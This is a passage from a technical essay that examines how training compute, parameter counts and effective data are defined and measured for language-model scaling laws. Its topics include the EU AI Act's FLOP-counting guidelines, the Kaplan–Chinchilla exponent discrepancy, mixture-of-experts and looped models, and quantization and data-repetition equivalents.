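Regulators have to settle these choices. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model whose training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs counts as posing systemic risk unless its provider successfully argues otherwise. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, include an annex on how to count FLOPs. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement of the Act on them.

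Providers must count all operations equally, whatever the precision. They don't have to include recomputation, so two providers could both comply while reporting figures a third apart for the same run. An estimate may be off by up to 30 percent of the reported figure, so a provider that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOPs could have used up to 10.4 × 10²⁴, which is above the threshold.

The European Commission accepts two methods for estimating training compute. A provider can count operations from the model's design, for which the Commission offers the formula 6ND, or multiply the number of chips by the training time, peak speed and utilization. In one of the Commission's examples, training a language model took 370,000 H100 chip-hours. With a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilization of 50 percent, this gives 6.5 × 10²³ FLOPs. At the 30 percent that Sevilla and colleagues recommend for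 language models, it would be about 4.0 × 10²³, which is outside the margin of error. The peak speed is also uncertain, because it doubles on an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic. A provider therefore needs to know the number format, even though the rules don't distinguish between formats.

A footnote restricts 6ND to models whose parameter count is well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. For 131,072 tokens the threshold is about 11,000 parameters, which every large language model far exceeds. The Commission probably meant the model's width, not its parameter count, since attention takes as many operations as the weights when the context is about twelve times the width. The 7-billion-parameter model above meets the condition as printed, but 6ND would miss at least 71 percent of the operations needed to train it with a context of 131,072 tokens.

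The Act's total is also broader than the C of a scaling law, because it includes the compute used to produce training data. If a provider generates 100 texts and trains on the best ten, it has to count the FLOPs for generating all 100. It doesn't have to count those for synthetic data that is publicly accessible. So two providers could train identical models on identical synthetic text and report different totals, because one generated the text privately and the other downloaded it.

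Companies and their critics disagree about such exclusions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, a set of recommendations from an industry association, also treats all number formats equally and excludes both recomputation and discarded versions of a model. It does so because training compute should track a model's capabilities, and operations that do not improve the final model are irrelevant to that. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) instead starts from the principle that developers should count all the compute a project uses. The first count is a proxy for what a model can do, while the second is a record of effort. The Commission's version is closer to the first, and the Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities. Such a figure depends on conventions at every step, as GDP does, but it can still serve its purpose.

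### Time and energy

Barba Roque and Cruz tested a version of the idea that C measures how much computing a run physically required, using time as the measure. For *FLOPs vs Real Work* (2026), they repeated an earlier study of convolutional layers, which are common in image recognition, on a newer NVIDIA chip. They varied a layer's shape while keeping its FLOPs constant and averaged 2,000 runs of each shape.

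Layers with equal FLOPs took very different times. When the filters that slide over the image grew and the image shrank to compensate, the time rose steadily until it suddenly dropped from 0.69 to 0.44 milliseconds. After that, the layer was faster than one that needed less than half as many FLOPs. In another series, layers ran 17 to 20 percent faster when the number of output channels was a multiple of 4. Barba Roque and Cruz suspect that these jumps came from the chip's memory and from NVIDIA's software, which chooses among several algorithms for convolution.

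Pedersen and colleagues did not test language models, but they report a case from large-scale training. A robotics team had left a debugging option switched on in a job on 256 chips. When the team removed it, utilization rose 2.5-fold, though the model required the same number of FLOPs.

Energy use is also only loosely tied to FLOPs, because much of the energy goes into moving numbers. In Lemieux and Overton's table, fetching 64 bits from high-bandwidth memory outside the chip takes 350,000 femtojoules, as much as 267 binary32 multiplications. Two programs that perform the same multiplications can use very different amounts of energy if one fetches each number once and the other fetches it repeatedly.

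### Logical compute

Lu uses this looseness to argue that C should be read as logical compute, the work that a model's design implies. The energy a run needs is then its logical compute divided by an efficiency, in logical FLOPs per joule. Padding, recomputation, memory traffic and debugging options left on by mistake all lower the efficiency without changing C.

Lu defines logical compute, C, by a reference version of the model that is dense (every weight is used for every token) and has uniform precision (all numbers have the same format). If a developer switches to 4-bit numbers, C stays the same and efficiency goes up. Lu's reason is that engineers generally try to reproduce the reference model's loss with fewer resources. If low-precision operations counted for less, each new format would change the meaning of C, and an improvement in engineering would look like a change in the law.

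The definition makes C invariant. This is more than a stipulation only when the loss also stays the same, which happens in some cases but not others.

Changing the chip, padding or recomputation doesn't change the loss, apart from rounding, because the training program still multiplies the same matrices and arrives at the same weights. This would be true however compute was defined. The kilowatt-hours used can change even though the loss doesn't, so logical compute is clearly the better variable here.

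Number formats are harder to account for. Suppose a 4-bit run ends with a higher loss than the reference model would have reached. If we still count its logical compute in full, then two runs with the same N, D and C have different losses, and C fails the test of sufficiency. Lu writes that optimizations leave the law intact when they "succeed", meaning that they preserve the loss. But if only successful runs count, the claim that equal logical compute gives equal loss is true by definition, like the perfect law for the invented "quality" Q. The claim is informative only where someone can predict which formats will preserve the loss. Experience with bfloat16 supports the claim for 16 bits, but developers have to check whether shorter formats preserve the loss.

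For sparse models, the definition doesn't settle what to count. One DeepSeek model uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token. A dense version with all 1.6 trillion would perform about 33 times as many operations per token, but it would calculate different outputs and probably reach a different loss. A dense model with 49 billion parameters would be no closer to the original. Using a small part of the weights for each token replaces the original calculation with a different one, whereas using fewer bits approximates it.

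Thomson's ideal engine is a precedent for defining a quantity by something that nobody builds. His definition was more than a convention because the laws of thermodynamics imply that all such engines have the same efficiency when they operate between the same two temperatures. No comparable theorem shows that all implementations with the same logical compute reach the same loss, so Lu's proposal rests on experience with particular formats and designs.

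Lu's reference model would also need a rule for masked attention and another that excludes Strassen's algorithm. With those rules, logical compute for a dense network with a short context reduces to 6ND, which does not determine the loss unless N and D are also known. With the 2022 constants, a model with four times Chinchilla's parameters and a quarter of its tokens has the same C, but its predicted loss is 1.983 instead of 1.937. The law for compute alone works because it assumes the best split between N and D at each budget. Logical compute therefore corresponds to something real only if N and D do.

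## Counting parameters: embeddings, sparse models and reused weights

Researchers have to decide which of the numbers in a model's file to include in the parameter count N, even though parameters look easier to count than operations. This decision caused much of the best-known disagreement about scaling laws. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows with compute C roughly as C^0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues found roughly C^0.5.

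### The embedding table

The embedding table stores one vector for each token in the vocabulary, so its size is the vocabulary size times the model's width d. A standard transformer has about 12 × layers × d² other weights. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the shares are:

| Width | Layers | Embedding table | Other weights | Embedding share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 6 | 8.2 million | 4.7 million | 63% |
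| 1,024 | 24 | 33 million | 302 million | 10% |
| 8,192 | 80 | 0.26 billion | 64.4 billion | 0.4% |

The last model is about the size of Chinchilla, and at that scale including the embedding table in N makes little difference. The choice matters much more for the small models that Kaplan and colleagues studied, some with as few as 768 non-embedding parameters. They left the table out of N.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, showed that this choice can turn an exponent of 0.5 into one near 0.73. They started from the shapes of Hoffmann and colleagues' models and fitted a formula for the total count, in which N excludes embeddings:

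N_total = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

The cube root appears because developers usually increase the width d and the depth together. The embedding table then grows in proportion to d and the other weights in proportion to d³.

Pearce and Song put this total into the joint law of 2022, replaced D by C/(6N), with C also excluding embeddings, and found the N that minimizes the loss at each C. The local exponent of this optimal N, its slope against C on logarithmic axes, varies with model size, so the relationship is not a power law. The exponent is β/(β + α/3) for very small models and β/(α + β) for very large ones. With the corrected constants from *Chinchilla Scaling*, these values are 0.76 and 0.51, and in between the exponent rises to about 0.98, near 2 million non-embedding parameters. Pearce and Song also simulated losses for 20 model sizes covering Kaplan and colleagues' range and fitted a single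 power law to the best models. Its exponent was 0.78, or 0.74 with the original constants of 2022.

The simulation assumes that the joint law holds for models about a hundred times smaller than any used to fit the formula for the total count. Pearce and Song therefore also trained five real models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The same models and losses gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out embeddings. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, also found the discrepancy this way, using transformers with only two layers.

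### Other causes of the discrepancy

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, worked at roughly the scale of the 2020 study, with more than 900 training runs and models of 5 to 901 million parameters. They began with a setup close to Kaplan and colleagues' and corrected one thing at a time. On RefinedWeb, a dataset of web text, the exponent for the best model size changed as follows:

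| Setup | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Close to the 2020 setup | 0.84 |
| Also counting the output layer's compute | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warmup | 0.60 |
| Also matching learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each model size, without decay | 0.50 |

The output layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score. In Kaplan and colleagues' models it probably shared its weights with the embedding table, which would explain why they left out its compute as well. But scoring the whole vocabulary takes a lot of arithmetic, unlike looking up a token's vector, which takes almost none. Leaving out the output layer understated compute by about 10 percent for Porian and colleagues' larger models and 90 percent for the smallest.

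Warmup is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises. It lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model, which was too long for the small ones. They needed extra tokens to get past it, so at small compute budgets the best choice seemed to be a very small model trained for a long time. This made the best model size appear to grow faster with compute than it does.

Both papers conclude that leaving out the compute of the vocabulary layers inflated the exponent, and that this error shrinks as models grow. Both also obtained an exponent near 0.5 without learning-rate decay, which counts against Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation. They differ over how much the omission explains. In Porian and colleagues' sequence, correcting it lowers the exponent by 0.13, out of a total drop of 0.34. But that sequence starts from the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues measured before adjusting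 for batch size, whereas Pearce and Song tried to explain the adjusted 0.73. When Porian and colleagues kept the tuned optimizer but restored the long warmup and left out the output layer again, they got 0.72.

Pearce and Song recommend counting all parameters, which gives a more consistent law for dividing compute between N and D. Researchers still do not agree on a convention, and *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026), for example, excludes embeddings. Kaplan and colleagues excluded them because models of different depths then fell closer to a single curve.

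### Depth and width

Two models can have the same N but very different shapes, and Kaplan and colleagues found that shape has little effect on loss over a wide range. At a similar parameter count, a model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600.

Loss changes slowly with N, so even a close match in loss can correspond to a large difference in N. Under the 2020 law, cutting the loss by 3 percent takes about 1.5 times as many parameters. So for models with extreme shapes, N may predict loss only about as well as a count that is off by 50 percent. Researchers usually avoid the problem by restricting the shapes they study. Porian and colleagues, for instance, kept the ratio of width to number of layers between 32 and 64.

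### Mixtures of experts

In an ordinary transformer, N is the number of values the model stores and, apart from embeddings, also a measure of the arithmetic it does for each token. Mixture-of-experts models separate the two. They replace the feed-forward part of a layer, which processes each token separately, with many smaller networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. In the Ling 2.0 models in *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the router chooses 8 of 256 experts in a layer for each token. One more expert is always active, so about 3.5 percent of the layer's experts process each token.

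The compute for such a model is about 6D times the active parameters, but its loss also depends on the total. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, define sparsity S as the share of experts that a token does not use, and fit

L = e + a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + d/((1 − S)^δ N^γ)

where N is the total count. At a fixed compute budget, sparser models reached a lower loss, and the best models had more parameters in total but fewer active ones. When Abnar and colleagues fixed the total as well, increasing sparsity helped only up to a point, unless the model was large for its budget. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, cover dense and sparse models with one law, which uses active parameters, training tokens and the number of experts.

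Two models can have the same total and active parameter counts but different designs. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) lists two models, each with 92.7 million parameters, of which 81.8 million are active. One has 8 experts per layer and uses 4 of them for each token, while the other has 64 much smaller experts per layer and uses 32.

*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* reports separate fits of Abnar and colleagues' formula for different expert sizes. Each fit predicted the losses of held-out models to within half a percent, but the coefficients changed substantially with expert size. The paper's Amazon researchers therefore added expert size to the formula. The data determined only two of the new law's 11 coefficients, the exponents for training tokens and expert size. They did not determine the exponent for total parameters, because changes in other coefficients could offset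 a change in it. The term c/(1 − S)^λ rises with sparsity in the Amazon fit but falls in Abnar and colleagues' fit, though the Amazon researchers define sparsity as a share of parameters instead of experts.

*Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) uses five variables, including the proportion of experts that are always active. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) reports that the advantage of sparse models over dense ones grows with the compute budget, so idle parameters can't be converted to active ones at a fixed rate.

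### Looped models

Unlike ordinary transformers, looped models use some weights several times for each token. Typically, a few layers at the start and end run once, and a block of layers in the middle runs r times. Each extra pass through the block takes as much arithmetic as a new block would, but adds no parameters.

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, compared 1, 2, 4 and 8 passes in 116 training runs. They kept the number of layer computations constant by making the repeated block shorter as r increased. In the joint law they replaced N with

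N_once + r^φ × N_repeated

The exponent φ measures how much repeating a block helps, on a scale where 0 means repetition is useless and 1 means it is as good as adding new blocks. The measured value was 0.46, so running a block four times is worth about 1.9 different blocks. A looped model with 410 million parameters and four passes matched an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as an ordinary one with a billion.

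The value of φ depends on the training method and the architecture. It fell to 0.38 when Schwethelm and colleagues skipped the backward pass for the early loops to save compute, and rose to 0.65 when they gave the model several parallel channels for passing information between loops. The type of data may also matter, since *Loo-P beyond Language* (2026) reports that vision tasks favour weight sharing at equal compute.

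The power r^φ also has no upper limit, while real models seem to gain less and less from each extra pass. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi, 2026) fitted several formulas to models with up to 8 passes and used them to predict losses at 16. The typical error was 0.257 nats when each pass counted as a full set of new parameters, 0.031 with a power law and 0.009 with a formula that levels off. The benefit of extra passes levelled off later in models with more experts, perhaps because the router can choose different experts on each pass.

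### Intrinsic measures of size

Statisticians and learning theorists have proposed measures of how many parameters a model effectively uses, rather than how many it stores, such as effective degrees of freedom, effective dimension and the learning coefficient. None of the scaling laws described above uses these measures, and no established law relates a language model's loss to any of them.

Effective degrees of freedom measure how closely predictions follow random noise in the training targets. If the noise has variance σ², the definition is

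df = (1/σ²) × the sum over training examples of the covariance between target and prediction

In ordinary linear regression with p independent predictors, the number of degrees of freedom equals p. Penalizing large coefficients reduces it. In 2016, Tianxiang Gao and Vladimir Jojic estimated the degrees of freedom of neural network classifiers and found values far below the parameter count, by several orders of magnitude on some real datasets.

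Effective dimension counts the directions in which the training data constrain the weights. If the loss at the trained weights has curvatures h₁, h₂ and so on in independent directions, and z is a chosen threshold, the effective dimension is the sum of h/(h + z) over those directions. For a model with three parameters, curvatures of 100, 1 and 0.001 and z = 1 give 0.99 + 0.5 + 0.001, or about 1.5. In 2020 Wesley Maddox, Gregory Benton and Andrew Gordon Wilson measured effective dimension in image classifiers of different widths. Once the networks were large enough to fit their training data, making them wider lowered both the effective dimension and the test error. Effective dimension is a poor substitute for N because it describes the solution that training found rather than the network's capacity.

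The learning coefficient, λ, comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models whose parameters are partly redundant. When ε is small, the region of weight settings whose expected loss is within ε of the minimum has a volume that scales roughly as ε^λ. In a model with p parameters and no redundancy, λ is p/2.

A redundant parameter need not raise a model's learning coefficient. The models y = cx and y = abx can represent the same functions, but the second has two parameters instead of one. Both have a learning coefficient of 1/2, because changing a and b while keeping their product fixed leaves the function the same.

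Researchers estimate a local version of λ for real networks by randomly perturbing the trained weights and measuring how much the loss rises. Edmund Lau and colleagues tested such an estimator on networks with up to 100 million parameters and no nonlinear steps, because theory gives the exact value for these networks. They and others have also applied it to image classifiers and small language models.

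### The four tests

The raw parameter count is not invariant under redescription, because y = abx has two parameters but describes the same functions as y = cx, which has one. Adding an expert that the router never selects would also raise a model's total count without changing any output. The learning coefficient is the same however one writes the model, and so is df, because it depends only on predictions. Effective dimension is not invariant, because it depends on curvatures. In many networks, multiplying the weights into a unit by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 changes these curvatures without changing any output.

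N and D together are largely sufficient to predict loss among dense transformers of ordinary shape trained with one recipe. Sparse or looped models with equal parameter counts can have quite different losses. Even for dense models, a loss formula with separate terms for N and D may be too simple. *Skaling* (2026) combines the two terms as Kaplan and colleagues did, and on one dataset this cut the error in extrapolating to larger models by about two thirds. The intrinsic measures have no better record. For example, any model that exactly reproduces n noisy training targets has df = n, however well it predicts new data.

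N is the easiest of these quantities to measure independently, and a developer knows it before training starts. Measuring the learning coefficient or effective dimension requires a trained model, and estimating df usually requires retraining on altered targets. They are therefore less useful for planning, though not necessarily less natural, since physicists also measure many properties of materials only after making them. The adjusted count for looped models is not an independent measurement, because φ comes from the losses that the law is meant to predict.

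The learning coefficient, λ, has the clearest theoretical role. Watanabe proved that, for Bayesian learning, the expected excess error on new data is approximately λ/n for a large number of examples n. But developers don't train language models with Bayesian learning, and the data term in the 2022 law falls only as D^−0.28, much more slowly than 1/D. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) gives the active count a theoretical role too, in an error bound where the active parameters determine how well a model can approximate its target. Adding experts without raising the active count only makes this bound worse, so the bound cannot explain why extra experts lower the loss in experiments.

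The total parameter count may instead measure how much knowledge a model can store. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) cites a finding that language models store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. If so, reusing weights should help more with reasoning than with recall. Chen and colleagues compared a looped model with an ordinary one that had about twice as many parameters, using equal training compute. With five passes, the looped model scored 41.2 percent on school mathematics problems, against 42.9 percent for the ordinary model, and 27.0 percent on trivia questions, against 39.8 percent. However, the looped model was trained on half as much text, which could explain part of the difference in trivia.

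## Effective parameters and effective data: equivalents read off a reference curve

When a model's design or training method differs from what a scaling law assumes, researchers often keep the law and adjust one of its inputs. For example, the looped model with 410 million parameters matched an ordinary one with 580 million, so one can say it has 580 million effective parameters.

### The recipe

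To calculate an effective quantity, researchers fit a reference curve to the losses of ordinary models. They then train the unusual model, measure its loss, and look up the parameter count or number of tokens at which the reference curve gives the same loss. Some researchers use the same procedure to express whole training methods as equivalent amounts of compute.

Suppose a developer trains a model of Chinchilla's size on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, but rounds its weights to a few bits, and the loss ends up 0.01 nats above the 2022 curve. If the model-size term takes the blame, it rises from 0.0835 to 0.0935, and

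N_eff = 70 billion × (0.0835 / 0.0935)^(1/0.34) ≈ 50 billion

The calculation would give the same 50 billion effective parameters if a bug, rather than rounding, had raised the loss by 0.01. One could also attribute the increase to the data term, in which case the model has all its parameters but only 1.13 trillion effective tokens. A single loss value isn't enough to tell whether rounding reduced the effective parameters by 28 percent or the effective data by 19 percent.

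An equivalent exists whenever the reference curve falls steadily and passes through the measured loss. This is true of any decreasing function, so the existence of an effective parameter count does not show whether it is a natural quantity. The count is also sensitive to small changes in loss, because loss changes slowly with N. In the example, changing the loss by half a percent changed the parameter count by more than a quarter.

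The conversion becomes informative when it predicts losses that were not used to calculate it. If the format multiplies the effective parameter count by a fixed factor, so that 70 billion parameters count as 50 billion, then 7 billion should count as 5 billion, regardless of the number of training tokens. In the joint law, a fixed multiplier m changes the model-size term to A/(mN)^α and leaves E, B and both exponents unchanged, which is equivalent to changing the unit of N. Experiments could easily show that the format does not behave this way.

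### Rounding as a loss of parameters

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, carried out 465 training runs, with models of 30 to 220 million parameters and up to 26 billion tokens. They rounded various parts of the networks to integer formats of 3 to 12 bits and compared the results with 16-bit models. For weights of P bits, they fitted

N_eff = N(1 − e^(−P/γ))

where γ measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. The first few bits matter most, and at high precision N_eff approaches N. They found the same pattern for activations, the intermediate results that pass between layers, and for the cache of earlier results that attention uses. Each part has its own γ, and the factors multiply:

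N_eff = N(1 − e^(−P_w/γ_w))(1 − e^(−P_a/γ_a))(1 − e^(−P_c/γ_c))

Two results suggest that this is more than relabelling. First, constants fitted to runs in which only one part of the network had low precision predicted the losses of runs with several low-precision parts about as well as constants fitted to those combinations. Second, Kumar and colleagues fitted the damage from further rounding after training substantially better with N_eff than with N, although they also needed a new term, because training in low precision makes a model more robust to later rounding.

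The evidence that rounding the weights reduces effective parameters, rather than effective data, is weaker. On held-out runs with rounded weights, the effective-parameter formula explained 82 percent of the variance. A formula that reduced data instead of parameters explained 74 percent, and one that reduced both explained 84 percent with one more constant. Kumar and colleagues chose effective parameters partly because they are simple and easy to interpret.

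Their formula also makes no distinction between exponent bits and significand bits. *Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training* (2025), by researchers at Tencent and several universities, reports 366 runs in floating-point formats, in which the formula deviated clearly from the measured losses. The deviations were largest for the shortest formats, such as one with a single bit each for exponent and significand. The paper leaves N alone and adds a penalty to the joint law:

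k × D^β / N^α, with k = log₂(block size) / (γ(x + 0.5)^δ (s + 0.5)^ν)

Here x is the number of exponent bits, s is the number of stored significand bits, and the block size is how many numbers share a scale factor. Exponent bits helped slightly more than significand bits.

One can still convert this penalty into lost parameters. Combining it with the model-size term and solving gives

N_eff = N(1 + kD^β/A)^(−1/α)

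The multiplier now depends on D, so the same model in the same format has fewer effective parameters the longer it trains. With the penalty, training beyond a certain amount of data raises the loss, while in the formula for N_eff more data always lowers it. In Kumar and colleagues' account, more data could raise the loss only when a finished model is rounded, and they also used an additive penalty for that case.

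### Different methods, different multipliers

Panferov, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *QuEST*, did not assume an exponential. They fitted a separate multiplier for each number of bits, using models of 30 to 800 million parameters trained with a new method. The method reshapes the distribution of the numbers before rounding them, and during training it ignores gradients for values that the rounding distorted badly. Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues (2026), in *1-Bit Wonder*, returned to the exponential formula for models with up to 3.9 billion parameters. They rounded only the weights and compared evenly spaced values with values chosen by clustering the weights. The formula fitted well in both cases, with γ at 3.71 for even spacing and 3.32 for clustering. The multipliers implied by these fits differ a great deal from those for QuEST:

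| Nominal bits | QuEST, weights and activations | Even spacing, weights only | Clustering, weights only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 8 | 1.02 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

(The weight-only figures allow for the storage of scale factors, so the actual number of bits differs slightly from the nominal one.)

Some of this spread arises because rounding both activations and weights does more harm than rounding weights alone. But the method matters even when the same parts have the same number of bits. With QuEST, 4-bit floating-point numbers gave a slightly higher loss than 4-bit integers. Panferov and colleagues state that the multiplier is defined for a given method. An effective parameter count therefore describes both a model and how it was trained, and a better training method raises the count even when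 the number of bits stays the same.

*1-Bit Wonder* reports a fitted exponent α of 0.55 for rounding with even spacing and 0.63 for rounding with clustering. These should match, because at high precision both kinds of rounding should disappear, leaving one ordinary model and one reference curve. Three model sizes may have been too few to determine α. But if the difference is real, the choice of rounding changes the shape of the curve, and no multiplier on N can express that.

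The form of the equation can also determine the conclusion. Maskey and colleagues asked how best to use a fixed amount of memory, which amounts to maximizing (1 − e^(−P/γ))/P, where P is the number of bits. This expression falls as P rises for every positive γ, so the fewest possible bits is always optimal under this formula, whatever data it is fitted to. By contrast, QuEST's freely fitted multipliers, divided by the number of bits, peak at 4 bits.

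Maskey and colleagues checked the advice by training three larger models whose weights take up the same memory: 4 billion parameters at 16 bits, 12 billion at 4 bits and 31 billion at 1 bit. These have about 4.0, 8.7 and 9.7 billion effective parameters under their clustering formula. Both low-bit models beat the 16-bit one on all twelve benchmarks. The 1-bit model beat the 4-bit one on nine, including a coding test where it scored 42.7 percent against 36.0, but lost on school mathematics, 45.3 against 48.5. So the formula predicts the right order for most tasks, but no single count could do so for all of them.

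### Repeated text as a smaller amount of new text

For data, the usual equivalent is the amount of fresh text that would have done as much good. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, many of them on several passes over the same text. They assumed that a token loses a fixed fraction of its remaining value each time the model sees it again. For U unique tokens and R repetitions, this gives

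D_eff = U + U × R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))

R is the number of passes minus one, and the fitted constant R* is about 15. Take a corpus of 100 billion tokens:

- After 4 passes, R is 3 and D_eff is 100 × (1 + 15(1 − e^(−0.2))), or about 372 billion tokens. The model processed 400 billion, so repetition cost very little.
- After 40 passes, R is 39 and D_eff is about 1.49 trillion, although the model processed 4 trillion. The fortieth pass alone adds less than 8 billion.

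D_eff never exceeds 1.6 trillion, however many passes follow. The result for 4 passes agrees with a direct comparison, in which a model with 8.7 billion parameters ended with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than that of a model of the same size trained on entirely fresh text.

The formula is much less reliable at 40 passes. Muennighoff and colleagues reported that it badly underestimated the loss of some models, such as those trained for 44 passes, because their loss started rising partway through training. The formula cannot represent such a rise, since D_eff only grows. They left this possibility out on purpose, expecting that suitable regularization (techniques that discourage a model from memorizing its training text) could prevent it.

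Lovelace and colleagues found that their law, in which the penalty for repetition depends on model size, fitted the 2023 runs better than the 2023 formula did. They also found some support for the point about regularization. Strong weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero during training, cut the penalty by about 70 percent. The penalty for repeating a token therefore depends on a setting that N, D and C do not include.

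In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the value of repeated tokens without assuming a formula for it. They trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters on varying amounts of fresh text, then used the resulting curves to read off how much fresh text the repeated text was equivalent to. On a second pass, a token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. After that, its value depended on the number of training tokens per parameter. By eight passes, the average repeated token was worth nothing or less at 5 tokens per parameter, but still about 0.65 of a fresh token at 300.

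In Chai and Xiong's experiments, the average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after four to five passes at up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300. The 2023 formula predicts about 25 passes in every case. The training recipe may explain part of the gap, because Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, but a constant R* can't reproduce the increase with tokens per parameter.

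About a quarter of the repeated runs for which Chai and Xiong had a suitable comparison ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text. Taken literally, this means that these models had less effective data than one copy of their training text. In a few cases, effective data could not be read off the reference curve at all, because the loss was higher than any on the measured part of the curve. Chai and Xiong got much better predictions by counting every token as fresh and adding a penalty that depends on R × N/U. The typical error in the logarithm of the loss was 3 percent, compared with 13 percent using effective data.

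Even the direction of a trend can depend on how one reads the curve. Chai and Xiong report that Tian Qin and colleagues, who inverted a fitted law, found that repeated tokens lose value as tokens per parameter increase. Chai and Xiong found the opposite. When they inverted a fitted law on their own runs, their trend disappeared, because errors of a few thousandths in the loss became large errors in effective data.

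Counts of passes and tokens also leave out the order and kind of text. Repeating each portion of the corpus many times in a row, instead of repeatedly going through the whole corpus, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte with N, U and R unchanged. In a small model trained for 16 passes, the loss on computer code ended 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while the loss on books had not risen.

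*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) uses the 2023 formula to compare ordinary language models with diffusion models, which learn to restore corrupted text, and so treats the conversion factor for repeated data as dependent on the training method. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies the later stage in which developers train a finished model on worked-out chains of reasoning. It finds that, at equal compute, more passes over a small set could give better results than fresh examples. In that case a repeated token would be worth more than a new one, which the 2023 formula does not allow.

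### Text from other sources

Training on one kind of text can also save data of another kind. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, took models already trained on a large body of language and trained them further on a smaller, different dataset. They calculated how much of the new data a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss from scratch. The data that pretraining saved in this way, which they call the effective data transferred, followed a power law when the new dataset was small:

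D_T = k × N^a × D_F^b

where D_F is the size of the new dataset. Dividing by D_F gives the exchange rate, k × N^a × D_F^(b−1), which changes with model size and, unless b is 1, with the amount of new data. But it changes by a rule, so measurements on small models can predict it for larger ones. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the exponents measure how general the model is and how close the two kinds of text are. Closeness has a direction here, since English may help with code more than code helps with English.

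The conversion is optional. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) models the loss directly as a function of pretraining steps and the number of new examples.

When researchers express the quality of text as a number of tokens, the result can depend on which test they use. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced part of an English corpus with Python code and found no harm to performance on English tasks until code made up more than half of the total. They concluded that adding code can double the effective data, and that four passes over the mixture should be as good as eight times the original text. They could not use loss for this comparison because the models had learned from different kinds of text, so they averaged scores on 19 tasks. Scores on two of these tasks, one of them a reasoning test, jumped as soon as the mixture contained any code, so for those tasks a token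 of code was worth more than a token of English.

Filtering raises the same problem. When Muennighoff and colleagues kept only the quarter of a corpus that another language model predicted best, training for nearly two passes over the remaining 44 billion tokens gave better results on their test tasks than training on 84 billion unfiltered tokens. Removing duplicated passages did not improve those results, though they note that it may still reduce memorization, which they did not measure.

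### Effective masses and charges

Equivalents are common and accepted in physics. An electron in a gallium arsenide crystal responds to an external force as if it had 0.067 times its normal mass. The surrounding atoms also act on the electron, and this effective mass accounts for their influence. As with effective parameters, one takes a formula for the simple case and solves for the value that fits.

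But physicists can measure this mass from how fast electrons circle in a magnetic field, and then use it to calculate how tightly an impurity in the crystal holds an extra electron. They multiply hydrogen's binding energy, 13.6 electronvolts, by 0.067 and divide by the square of 12.9, the factor by which the crystal weakens electric forces. This gives 5.5 thousandths of an electronvolt without using any measurement of the impurity's own binding energy. Measured values are a little under 6 thousandths.

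An effective quantity can vary. The electron's effective charge grows with collision energy, and quantum field theory describes how. In silicon, an electron's effective mass depends on what is being calculated. It is 0.26 electron masses for conductivity and 1.08 for counting the states available to electrons. Both values follow from two numbers, 0.98 and 0.19, that describe how an electron's energy varies with its motion along different directions in the crystal.

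The multipliers for precision and repetition shift with scale, task and method. That would be acceptable if researchers could predict the shifts, but they mostly discover each one by training more models. Of the work discussed here, Kumar and colleagues' use of N_eff to predict the damage from rounding weights after training comes closest to the calculation for gallium arsenide, though they took the extra term they needed from the same damage measurements.

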